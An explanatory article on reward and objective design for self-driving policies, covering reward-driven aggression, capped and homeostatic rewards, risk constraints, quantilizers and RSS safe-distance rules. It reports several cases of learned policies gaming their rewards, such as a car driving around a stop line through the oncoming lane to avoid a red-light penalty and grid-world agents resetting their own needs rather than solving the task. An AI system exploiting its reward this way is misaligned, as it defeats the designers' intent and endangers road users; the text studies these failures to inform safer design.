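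The policy gained two points of progress but had many more near misses. Its reward covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. A near miss did not reduce the reward, so even a tiny gain was enough to justify one. Raising the collision penalty would discourage near misses only to the extent that they sometimes lead to crashes.

Assertive driving can also be useful. In 1,000 scenes with dense traffic, merges and blocked lanes, the self-play policy scored 45 on the researchers' own scale, while the rule-based planner scored 24 and often failed to reach its goal.

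In the Tartu study, the better of the two policies had about as few collisions with vehicles and pedestrians as GigaFlow in CARLA tests, but it often failed to respect other road users' priority. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one case. The policy drove across in front of pedestrians already walking over a crossing 15% of the time, and it stopped for pedestrians waiting at the kerb in 39% of cases.

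The reward contained nothing about stop lines or giving way to pedestrians, so the policy learned to stop or give way only when it needed to avoid a collision. The stop line at a traffic light covered only the lanes entering the junction, and in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. Most of the other violations occurred because the training simulator and CARLA define running a red light differently.

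### Learned from the reward or copied from people

A car can also drive aggressively because it learned from people who do. The remedy depends on the cause, because changing the reward will not help a car that has copied tailgating from its training data, and better data will not help much if the reward still favours tailgating.

If aggression comes from the reward, it should change with the reward's weights, and the Tartu study provides good evidence that it does. During the last part of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one car with a collision weight below 0.1. If cars met at random, less than 20% of pairs would include such a car. The training used no human driving, so the cars cannot have copied their carelessness from human drivers. However, the effect may level off at higher weights. Cars with a very low penalty for hitting the edge of the road hit it more often, but raising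 the weight above 0.25 made no further difference.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies without driving data, so those policies cannot have learned their aggression by copying drivers. Adding recorded driving data to the training made the policies less aggressive. But that data came only from the self-driving car in each recording, which probably drives more carefully than most drivers, so data from ordinary traffic might not have the same effect.

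There is less evidence that models learn aggression by copying human drivers. A version of SMART is the imitation-trained model in the table of at-fault collisions. In tests by Distelzweig and colleagues, SMART was about as cautious as the rule-based planner. They also created aggressive, normal and cautious drivers by changing the reward weights of a single policy. The aggressive one crashed most, but its target speed was the closest to the average in Waymo's recordings. A model that copied the speed of human drivers could therefore look aggressive beside the normal and cautious ones. Researchers could test whether it would also copy human drivers' risky gaps by removing close following and late merges from the training data and seeing whether the model still produces them.

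## What a bounded objective prevents and how it fails

A reward that always increases with progress gives a car a constant incentive to push into gaps. A designer can weaken that incentive by modeling the objective on the psychological models. The reward can stop growing at an aspiration level, the car can have a limit on risk, or the reward can depend on returning to a set point. The car can also choose at random among the better actions. Each of these changes makes aggressive driving less rewarding, but each can also fail.

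### A reward that stops growing

The simplest change is to pay for speed $v$ only up to a desired speed $v_0$:

$$r(v) = \min\left(\frac{v}{v_0},\, 1\right)$$

If $v_0$ is 25 m/s, the car earns 0.8 per step at 20 m/s and 1 at any speed from 25 m/s upward. It gains nothing by speeding or by overtaking a car already doing 25 m/s. A cap like this kept the maximising driver at 100 km/h when she got a safer car.

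The cap has no effect below $v_0$. A car waiting at a junction receives no reward, so it gains as much by pushing into a gap as it would if the reward were uncapped. The cap therefore mainly affects driving on open roads and has little effect in heavy traffic.

A designer could instead cap the reward for the whole trip, say by giving 100 points for arriving before a deadline and no extra points for arriving earlier. A car with two minutes to spare then gains nothing by pushing in. But a car that will be five seconds late unless it pushes in would lose all 100 points. If a crash loses it 1,000 points, pushing in raises its expected score at any crash probability below 100/1,100, or about 9%. In the earlier example, where the car earned a point per metre, the figure was 2.5%. Simon's scale of satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes has this drawback whenever the outcome is in doubt. A reward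 that shrinks gradually with lateness would reduce it.

The maximum score for a trip still limits how much crash risk can be worthwhile. If that maximum is $B$, a crash carries a penalty of $C$ and the car can always score at least zero by waiting, no manoeuvre with a crash probability above $B/(B+C)$ can have a higher expected score than waiting. Lowering this limit to one in a million when $B = 100$ requires a penalty of about 100 million points, which would probably make an untrained car stay still.

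The aspiration level also has to be sensible. Srinivasan and colleagues' first reward, which made their car too timid, was in effect capped at a speed just above zero. A cap at the speed of the surrounding traffic would be more reasonable.

### A limit on risk

Instead of putting a price on danger, a designer can limit it. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which deals with intersections, sets the problem up as a constrained Markov decision process. The algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

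$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le b,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is a cost for unsafe behaviour and $b$ is the limit. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework for Safe and Robust* (2026) gives the same formula as the usual model for safe reinforcement learning.

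The limit removes the exchange rate between progress and crashes, so doubling the points for speed leaves the permitted amount of risk unchanged. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a common way of solving such problems, which is to maximise

$$\text{reward} - \lambda\,(\text{cost} - b).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ works like a collision penalty, except that the algorithm adjusts it during training. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is well within the limit. If the designer doubles the reward, $\lambda$ ends up doubling too.

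The formula limits an average, so it allows some very dangerous driving. If $b$ allows one crash per 10,000 trips, a policy could take no risk on 99 trips and a 1% risk of crashing on the hundredth, where risk brings the most reward. Taken literally, the formula also discounts later crashes. With ten steps per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash one minute into a trip counts about 1/400 as much toward the limit as a crash at the start.

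*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers several alternatives that researchers have tried in driving. One uses conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Another, the control barrier function, restricts the car's actions at each moment to keep it within a set of safe states. A designer could also require the probability of a collision in the next few seconds to stay below a limit at all times, which would be closest to the thresholds in the merging model of Siebinga and colleagues.

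However the designer defines the risk limit, a policy that maximises speed will usually operate at that limit. It takes more risk, up to the limit, as long as doing so increases its speed, so better brakes or sensors only let it go faster. Adding a cap on the reward for speed solves this on a quiet road, where the car can reach its desired speed while staying below the risk limit. In dense traffic, the car rarely reaches that speed, so it will still spend much of its time at the risk limit.

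### When the risk estimate is wrong

A car at its limit has no margin for errors in its risk estimate, and choosing the fastest permitted action makes those errors more harmful. Suppose a planner considers 100 safe manoeuvres and 100 faster ones that are too dangerous, and each dangerous one has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly passed as safe. A planner that picks the fastest permitted manoeuvre will choose a dangerous one 87% of the time, because it does so whenever at least one has been wrongly passed. A planner that picks at random from the permitted manoeuvres will do so about 2% of the time.

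Real errors tend to come in groups. The Driver's Risk Field doesn't account for cars hidden from view at a junction, so every fast path across the junction looks acceptable, and picking an acceptable path at random wouldn't help much.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a badly written reward, and that constrained methods assume the constraint itself is correct. Singha instead reduces the reward when estimates of an action's value disagree or when human raters disagree. This method cut reward exploitation by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, although the human raters were also simulated.

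An engineer could treat risk the same way and make the car more cautious wherever several risk estimates disagree. This should help in situations that are obviously unfamiliar. It will fail if all the estimates are wrong in the same way, which is likely when they come from the same data. For example, if ten networks were trained on data with no cyclists riding against traffic, all ten could classify the road as clear when one appears.

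### Any acceptable action

A car could take any action that meets its standards instead of maximising, as Simon's house seller does. But then the standards have to cover everything that matters. If they only require a speed of at least 20 m/s and a time to collision of at least 3 s, then driving at 45 m/s with a time to collision of 3 s is as acceptable as driving at 21 m/s with 10 s.

The choice among acceptable manoeuvres would depend on how the software searches. A planner that tries gentle manoeuvres first will drive gently. One that tries them in random order, and chooses again many times a second, may swerve left and right even though each choice is acceptable on its own. The simulated drivers of Siebinga and colleagues avoid this by first looking for small changes to their existing plan.

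An engineer might also find an acceptable trajectory by running an optimiser and checking that its answer passes. The car would then be maximising, even if it were described as satisficing. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses a more extreme version, in which a satisficing agent builds a maximiser because that is an effective way to reach its threshold.

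### A random choice among the better actions

The announcement presents a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, called the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the manoeuvres that human drivers make in a given situation. It ranks them by expected reward and picks at random from the top share $q$. Leaving aside ties at the boundary, Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the probability of action $a$ as

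$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top share } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $D(a)$ is its probability in the base distribution. With $q = 0.1$, the car picks from the best tenth of human manoeuvres and takes each of them ten times as often as people do.

A quantilizer never does anything that people never do, however well that would score. If people force their way into a tight gap in one merge out of 10,000, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ does so in at most one out of 1,000. A maximiser whose reward happens to favour the tight gap would do it every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

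Taylor proved that the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, even for harms that the reward leaves out. This is a weak guarantee for cars. People rarely crash, and when $q = 0.1$ the bound allows a vehicle to crash ten times as often, which would be unacceptable. The actual rate should be much lower if the reward penalises crashes, but the bound doesn't guarantee that.

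MIRI also warns that quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and driving consists of repeated choices. Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre takes three unusual steps in a row. A car that quantilises each step separately could make it up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as often as people do. Quantilising over whole trips would limit the factor to ten, but the designer would need recordings of very many trips.

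Carey tested quantilizers on three simple tasks with misleading rewards: driving a toy car out of a valley, making a simulated robot hop and playing video pinball. They beat a reward maximiser on all three. However, they clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations only on the hopping task, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Carey's theoretical guarantee for quantilizers applied only to pinball, not to the hopping task where they did best. A designer with good recordings of careful drivers may do about as well by imitating those drivers.

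Google DeepMind's report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt that optimising less strongly is worthwhile, because it weakens all of an agent's planning. A capped reward avoids this drawback because the planner can still search as hard as its computer allows for the safest way to travel at 25 m/s.

### Rewards for returning to a set point

Set-point models also have a counterpart in reinforcement learning. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review a theory in which an animal's reward is the reduction of a drive, such as hunger. The drive $d$ is the distance between the animal's internal state $H$ and its set point, and the reward for one step is

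$$r_t = d(H_t) - d(H_{t+1}).$$

Suppose a car's headway set point is 2 s. The car earns a reward of 0.5 for opening the gap from 1.5 to 2 s and loses 0.5 for opening it to 2.5 s. If it starts at 2 s, closes up and then drops back to 2 s, the gains and losses cancel, apart from a small loss due to discounting. The car therefore cannot accumulate reward by repeating a manoeuvre, as it could if it were rewarded for every vehicle it overtook.

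Yoshida and colleagues point out that maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising the discounted sum of future deviations. The agent therefore still optimises, and will accept a larger deviation now to avoid deviations later. A car with set points for both headway and speed might pull in 0.5 s behind another vehicle to get back to its desired speed sooner.

It matters a great deal which variable has the set point. If the variable is risk, the target is 1 and the risk on an empty road is 0.2, the car can earn 0.8 by driving more dangerously. The designer can prevent this by using a one-sided drive,

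$$d = \max(0,\ \text{risk} - \text{limit}),$$

which is zero whenever risk is below the limit. This turns the set-point rule into a threshold rule.

Combining several needs into one drive can also make a safe gap less valuable when the car is late. Suppose the drive is the straight-line distance from the set points for headway and punctuality, and the reward is the reduction in drive. If only the headway is off, by one unit, correcting it earns a reward of 1. If the car is also three units late, correcting the headway reduces the drive from $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ to 3 and earns only 0.16. Yoshida and colleagues list this as a realistic feature of animals, in which one strong need can suppress the value of meeting another. Adding up the squared deviations instead avoids the problem, because correcting the headway then earns 1 however late the car is.

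### A capped reward that still failed

Without discounting, the total homeostatic reward over an episode equals the starting drive minus the final drive, because the gains and losses along the way cancel out. The drive cannot fall below zero, so the total can never exceed the starting drive. Exploiting such a reward therefore seems not to be worth the effort.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this in a grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, and less if it takes longer. The agent also has three needs, which it relieves by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so the satisfaction reward can total at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75.

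Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents with this action learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, with a locked room and a ball, agents with the action learned to solve it in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 without it.

The reward did not favour giving up. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked for the first task, the agent could earn at least 1.46 points by resetting its needs once or twice and then reaching the goal. The trained agents averaged about 0.7. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14% to 17% of episodes.

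In one of the settings, Metoyer also charged the agent for each reset.

| Cost per reset | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |
| No reset action | 20 of 20 | – |

With the task reward alone, 11 of 20 runs succeeded. Adding the satisfaction reward therefore helped when the agent could earn it only through the task, but hurt when the agent could also give it to itself.

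Metoyer had expected a cost of 0.1 to be too low and predicted that only about 3 of 20 runs would succeed. Metoyer wrote down hypotheses like this one before each round of training, and 9 of the 23 were not supported.

### Why the cap did not help

The cap limits how much an agent can gain by resetting its needs, but that gain is still easy to get. An agent that acts at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which should keep its needs low and earn most of the 0.75 points without any learning. The goal reward is larger, but a random agent rarely finds it.

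Metoyer suggests that the frequent small rewards for resetting outweighed the rare reward for reaching the goal. The learning algorithm rescales rewards within each batch of experience, which may have made this worse. Metoyer did not test this explanation, but some of the data fit it. Almost all the agents reached the goal by chance early in training, and of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only 7 had partly learned to get there before their performance declined.

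The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, and in two of the four settings they pressed the reset less often than a random agent would. They are better described as never having learned the task than as preferring the reset to it.

Some agents without the reset action got stuck in another unproductive behavior. When needs grew quickly, up to 18 of 20 runs ended with the agent repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, which relieved one need while the other two stayed high. This behavior earned much less than reaching the goal and did not persist in the second task.

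### From a grid to a road

The experiment disproves the general claim that a capped reward is safe from exploitation, but it gives much less evidence about how often a car would fail this way. Metoyer used two small tasks and one learning algorithm with almost the same settings throughout. The agents learned from scratch and received the task reward only at the goal, whereas a driving policy often starts by imitating people or gets a reward every few seconds for reaching a waypoint. Either difference should make the real task easier to find. The penalty of 0.1 also has no equivalent in driving, since it depends on the size of the other rewards.

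The failure was also not aggressive. In a car, it would look more like wandering without ever arriving, which is a nuisance but easy to notice in testing.

A car may be able to change an internal signal without changing conditions on the road. If it estimates risk from a forward-facing camera, it can lower the estimate by turning until the obstacle is out of view. If it counts as delayed only while it is stationary, it can avoid registering a delay by creeping forward at a red light. A designer who uses an internal signal as a reward should look for actions like these and either remove or penalize them.

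### The case for bounded objectives

Pihlakas (2024) argues in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* that designers should use bounded objectives much more. Most biological needs have an optimal range, and too much food or water is harmful in itself. A bounded objective gives an agent less to gain from extreme actions. Pihlakas also wants agents to balance several objectives, so that a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. For driving, this would mean that no amount of saved time compensates for a dangerously small gap.

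Pihlakas treats most safety objectives as soft limits, whose weight rises exponentially as the deviation grows. A car with a soft limit would start to back off before reaching a dangerous level, instead of driving right at the limit. The designer would again have to choose how to weigh safety against progress, though the relative weight of safety would rise rapidly as danger increased.

The best policy in Metoyer's experiments did solve the task, so the results do not contradict the argument about incentives. They concern whether a learning algorithm finds that policy. Pihlakas's own benchmarks suggest that finding the best policy is often difficult. The benchmarks are small grid worlds. One task rewards eating without limit, another penalises eating too little or too much, and a third applies the same penalties to both food and drink. The table gives average scores when the layout varied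 between episodes.

| Task | Random actions | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food within a range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink within a range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The best trained agents matched the hand-written rules when more food was always better, but did no better than random when it was not. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, showed the same pattern, although Pihlakas gave it only one trial per task. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) also describes language models that fail on simplified versions of such tasks in ways that resemble a runaway maximiser.

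The hand-written rules show that the bounded tasks are possible, and even easy for someone who knows what the agent should do. This is a reason to program a car's aspiration level and safety limits directly, as Kolekar and colleagues did, rather than expect a learning algorithm to learn moderation from a reward.

### Training with and without a limit

Limits on risk have done better in training than homeostatic rewards. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) compared two groups of simulated robots, one trained with a limit that gives extra weight to bad outcomes and the other trained by a standard algorithm without a limit. The robots trained with the limit had no violations in the navigation tasks. In some tasks, including one that involved pushing an object, they also earned more reward than the others. In speed tasks, they moved forward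 more cautiously.

A limit therefore doesn't always reduce performance, at least for simulated robots with nobody else around. Traffic is harder, because other drivers react and may take advantage of a cautious car. A fair test for cars would train the same policy twice, with the same reward and traffic, and add the limit in only one run. It should count near misses as well as crashes, since a policy that drives right at its limit could crash less often and still leave gaps small enough to frighten other road users.

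## Where to set the threshold in an automated vehicle

An engineer who gives a vehicle a limit on risk still has to choose its value. The distance at which people feel comfortable is a poor guide to how much room a machine needs, although copying people is the obvious approach. An engineer who took that approach would program the vehicle to stay above a headway of about 2 s, where drivers in the simulator experiments began to feel uncomfortable.

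### Why a human limit does not transfer

Drivers learn their safety margins from experience, so a driver who has been lucky may feel comfortable following the car ahead too closely. A vehicle that copied this driver would also follow too closely.

The margin also shrinks when drivers are in a hurry, as it did on the Swedish airfield. An engineer would have to decide whether to copy relaxed drivers or hurried ones, and recordings of ordinary traffic mix the two.

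Finally, a threshold copied from human drivers could be too cautious or too risky for an automated vehicle, because human margins suit human abilities. Suppose a driver needs 1.5 s to react when the car ahead brakes, and both cars then brake equally hard. At a headway of 2 s, she has half a second to spare. A vehicle that reacts in 0.5 s would have the same time to spare at a headway of 1 s. But the driver may also notice brake lights three cars ahead and slow down early. A vehicle that can't do this needs a longer headway than its reaction time alone would require.

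### Calculating a safe distance

Designers can instead calculate the margin from physics. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. A car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from hitting it, so no design can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. RSS therefore aims only to ensure that the vehicle never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by others.

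RSS has five rules. A vehicle must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where its view is limited, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The rule about limited views covers the danger of cars hidden at a junction, which the Driver's Risk Field misses.

The rule about the car in front leads to a formula for the case in which the front car, travelling at $v_f$, suddenly brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$, the hardest braking that the rear car has to allow for. The rear car, travelling at $v_r$, takes a time $\rho$ to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during that time. It then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, the least braking that the rule requires.

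The rear car brakes less hard than the front car, so once their speeds are equal, the gap only shrinks until both have stopped. It is therefore enough to compare where they stop. The minimum safe distance is how far the rear car travels minus how far the front car travels:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}$$

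If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s², and the braking rates are 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The rear car covers 15.25 m before it brakes, by which time it is doing 31 m/s. It needs another 120.1 m to stop, and the front car stops in 56.3 m. The safe distance is

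$$15.25 + 120.1 - 56.3 \approx 79\ \text{m},$$

which is a headway of 2.6 s.

When the gap becomes shorter than this, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more after the response time, until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the car in front, if their assumptions hold. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the car still has just enough room to stop, so it reaches the next safe moment without a collision, and the same argument applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked version of the proof.

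The car-following rule is a threshold rule because it requires nothing of a car that is 80 m or 200 m behind. With these values, it is stricter than the limit most drivers set for themselves. In the simulator, people who followed a car as closely as they comfortably could kept an average time gap of under 2 s, although those asked to keep their normal distance at 100 km/h averaged about 3 s.

### How the assumptions change the answer

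The 79 m distance depends heavily on the values in the formula. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time, with both cars still travelling at 30 m/s.

| Assumption | Safe distance | Headway |
|---|---|---|
| Values as above | 79 m | 2.6 s |
| Response takes 1.5 s | 127 m | 4.2 s |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 60 m | 2.0 s |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 39 m | 1.3 s |
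| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 19 m | 0.6 s |
| Front car can stop instantly | 135 m | 4.5 s |

The same formula can therefore justify tailgating at 0.6 s or a gap so long that few drivers would keep it. The last row applies the old advice to be able to stop within the clear road ahead, which Gibson and Crooks treated as a limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this advice because it would not allow a normal flow of traffic.

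They argue that regulation should set these values, because the values determine what a driver may assume about other people. A vehicle's maker can measure its response time and braking, but the value for how hard the car ahead might brake depends partly on a judgement about which rare events are worth preparing for. For example, a front car that runs into a stationary truck decelerates at far more than 8 m/s².

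The guarantee fails when an assumption is wrong, though not always disastrously. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops 11 m sooner. The rear car could then hit it, if it was at exactly the safe distance and accelerating when the front car started braking. If the rear car then braked only as hard as the rule requires, it would hit the front car at about 34 km/h. If it braked at 8 m/s², it would stop with room to spare.

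### When other drivers fill the gap

On a busy motorway, other drivers may move into a gap of 79 m. If a car 4.5 m long pulls into the middle, the automated vehicle is left about 37 m, or 1.2 s, behind it. The vehicle then has to drop back by about 42 m to restore the gap, which delays it by 1.4 s. Even twenty such cut-ins would add only 28 s to the journey, so the lost time is a weak reason to follow more closely.

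The braking is more of a problem. If the vehicle applied the following-distance rule as soon as the other car was in its lane, it would have to slow from 30 m/s to about 25 m/s at 4 m/s². Its passengers and the driver behind would notice. An engineer could let the vehicle drop back gently after a cut-in, but the proof would then not apply for several seconds.

Long gaps also affect other drivers by reducing the number of cars a road can carry. At 30 m/s, one lane carries about 1,290 cars an hour with a headway of 2.6 s and about 2,180 with a headway of 1.5 s. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require the rules to be useful as well as safe, and warn that overly defensive vehicles would block traffic and confuse human drivers.

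RSS does not require a car to speed up when someone follows it too closely. Such a rule could conflict with the need to brake for the car ahead. A tailgater therefore can't make the vehicle speed up, whereas one could in the merging model of Siebinga and colleagues.

### A soft limit and a hard limit

Read literally, the RSS rule requires no response from a car that is 80 m behind but firm braking from one that is 78 m behind. Braking at 4 m/s² is harsher than the 3 m/s² at which the reward in the Tartu study began to penalise discomfort. A vehicle that drove at this limit would repeatedly brake hard. It needs an outer limit, where it starts to ease off, as well as an inner one that it must not cross.

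*Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to have two limits. Its planner extends the Driver's Risk Field to traffic rules, such as waiting for a green light. It defines risk as the expected cost of all the bad events that might follow, giving later events less weight.

The planner first used a single limit. In a simulated encounter with a pedestrian on a crossing, hitting the pedestrian had a cost of 8. As the limit rose from 0.1 to 1 to 5, the car stopped closer to the crossing. With a limit of 10, it hit the pedestrian. But when a situation is already risky, the planner may find no plan that satisfies a low limit. A limit high enough for the worst situations makes the car too aggressive in ordinary ones.

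The improved planner has a soft limit $r_s$ and a hard limit $r_h$. It maximises

$$\text{progress} - K\xi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{risk} \le r_s + \xi \le r_h, \quad \xi \ge 0,$$

where progress means reaching the destination, preferably soon, and $\xi$ is how far the planner lets risk exceed the soft limit. Below the soft limit, extra risk costs nothing, which stops the car from being timid about trivial dangers. Between the limits, each unit of risk costs $K$. The planner rejects anything above the hard limit, however much progress it offers.

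Qi and colleagues set the soft limit on risk at 1 and the hard limit at 2, and tested the planner in three simulated scenarios. When roadworks blocked the lane, the car went around them through the oncoming lane, which had a lower cost than the pavement or the roadworks. The highest risk was 1.46 in that scenario, 1.51 in a turn across oncoming traffic and 0.8 at the pedestrian crossing. The planner thus exceeded the soft limit when it had to, but stayed within the hard limit. These are easy tests, however, because the researchers chose the costs by hand and the oncoming car in the turning scenario always drove straight ahead.

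The two limits resemble the comfort and dread boundaries that Bärgman and colleagues proposed for human drivers. Between the limits, however, the planner optimises a trade-off between risk and progress, and $K$ sets how much progress it gives up to reduce risk. If $K$ is too low, the car will cross the soft limit whenever doing so saves time, and only the hard limit will constrain its risk. The car also needs a fallback, such as braking as hard as it can, for when no plan satisfies the hard limit.

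### What the person in the car feels

A vehicle can keep a provably safe distance and still frighten the people inside. *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk* (Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on this fear, in which eight people each rode twelve laps of a test track in an automated Nissan Leaf. The laps included bends, two junctions and a van parked just outside the lane. The researchers counted a section of track as risky if the person made a worried comment or took over the controls, and compared these responses with the highest value of the Driver's Risk Field in that section.

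In bends, the share of risky sections rose from almost none when the calculated risk was low to almost all when it was high. An S-shaped curve fitted the averages very well (r² = .98), but the fit was looser beside the parked van (r² = .59). At the junctions, the calculated risk was never high, yet five of the eight people sometimes complained or took over, which is consistent with the model's known weakness there.

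Like the simulator ratings, the S-shaped curve cannot show whether each person had a sharp limit, because it is an average. All eight participants were male Nissan test drivers who sat in the driver's seat and could intervene at any time. An ordinary passenger with no controls might become uneasy sooner.

He, Happee and Wang (2023), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, measure risk by how much the car would have to change its velocity, by braking or steering, to avoid a collision. Their model also allows for uncertainty about what other drivers will do and for how severe a crash would be. In its basic form, the measure is zero when the car's velocity is already safe, as in a threshold model, although He and colleagues base it on Fuller's theory. The model generally predicted people's ratings better than three other models in two datasets, one on merging and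 one on avoiding obstacles.

One of those other models is a simple formula from an earlier simulator experiment. It predicts the risk, on a scale from 0 to 10, that people feel when a car merges in front of them and brakes:

$$\text{felt risk} = 9.384 - 2.473\ln g - 0.038\,Y - 0.201\,b + 0.470\,F$$

Here $g$ is the smallest gap in metres, $Y$ is the number of years the person has had a licence, $b$ is the merging car's acceleration (negative when it brakes), and $F$ is 1 for women and 0 for men. Halving the gap adds 1.7 points, whether it shrinks from 20 m to 10 m or from 10 m to 5 m. Someone with ten years' less experience would need a gap about 17% larger to feel equally safe, and a woman would need one about 21% larger than a man with the same experience. These personal differences are rough estimates because there were only 25 participants, but they suggest that no single gap will feel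 equally safe to everyone.

*Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour* (He, 2024) also found that people trusted the automation less after a risky encounter. Telling them what the car was about to do, especially aloud, made them feel safer, but this was not enough in highly critical situations. A company can therefore reassure passengers to some extent without changing how the car drives.

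### Headways that passengers accept

In *How speed and visibility influence preferred headway distances in highly automated driving*, Siebert and Wallis (2019) put 35 students in a simulated car that drove itself behind another vehicle. The students moved a lever to rate their comfort at each of ten headways. The table gives the shortest headway that most students rated as comfortable. The last column gives the RSS distance as a headway, calculated with the values used above.

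| Speed | Clear view | Fog | Behind a truck | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 1.6 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.25 s | 1.75 s | 1.75 s | 2.5 s |
| 150 km/h | 1.0 s | 1.25 s | 1.5 s | 3.4 s |

As speed rises, the students accept shorter headways, even though a car needs longer ones to stop safely. At 150 km/h on a clear day, most of them were comfortable at less than a third of the RSS headway. Comfort would therefore be a dangerous basis for a hard limit at high speed. It is more useful for setting the soft limit at low speed, where the RSS distance is too short for comfort in fog or behind a truck.

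The effect of speed is surprising, because people who steered or drove themselves in similar experiments had much the same limit at every speed. *Car-following in self-, assisted-, and autonomous driving* (Siebert, 2017) suggests that the difference arises because passengers do not have to worry about their own steering errors, which are more dangerous at high speed. The type of road could also explain the difference, since the students saw 50 km/h on a city street with one lane each way and 150 km/h on a motorway with three. The car ahead never braked, so the students did not experience what a short headway can lead to.

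Comfort also kept rising well beyond these minimum headways. At 150 km/h in clear weather, the median comfort rating rose from 51% at 1 s, barely better than neutral, to 97% at 4 s. This fits poorly with Summala's model, in which extra distance should not matter once a driver is comfortable. An automated vehicle designed to keep the shortest acceptable headway would therefore be less comfortable for passengers than one that keeps a longer headway.

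The evidence from these experiments favours a longer gap than the minimum when passengers are not in a hurry, but it does not show whether passengers on a real trip would want the car to drive as they do or more carefully. The students had no destination to reach, so a long gap had no drawback for them. Kolekar and colleagues had planned to compare the two styles more directly, with one set of laps that replayed manual driving and another that replayed it at 90% of the speed, but they dropped the comparison because the car could not reproduce the planned laps accurately enough.

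### Assertiveness as a setting

Some carmakers already let customers choose how their car drives. Tesla has offered driving profiles such as Chill and Assertive in its driver-assistance software. In 2022 it recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States to remove a feature that let them roll slowly through stop signs.

Passengers in a driverless taxi depend more on the operator's choice. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, said that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One pedestrian said a car began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front.

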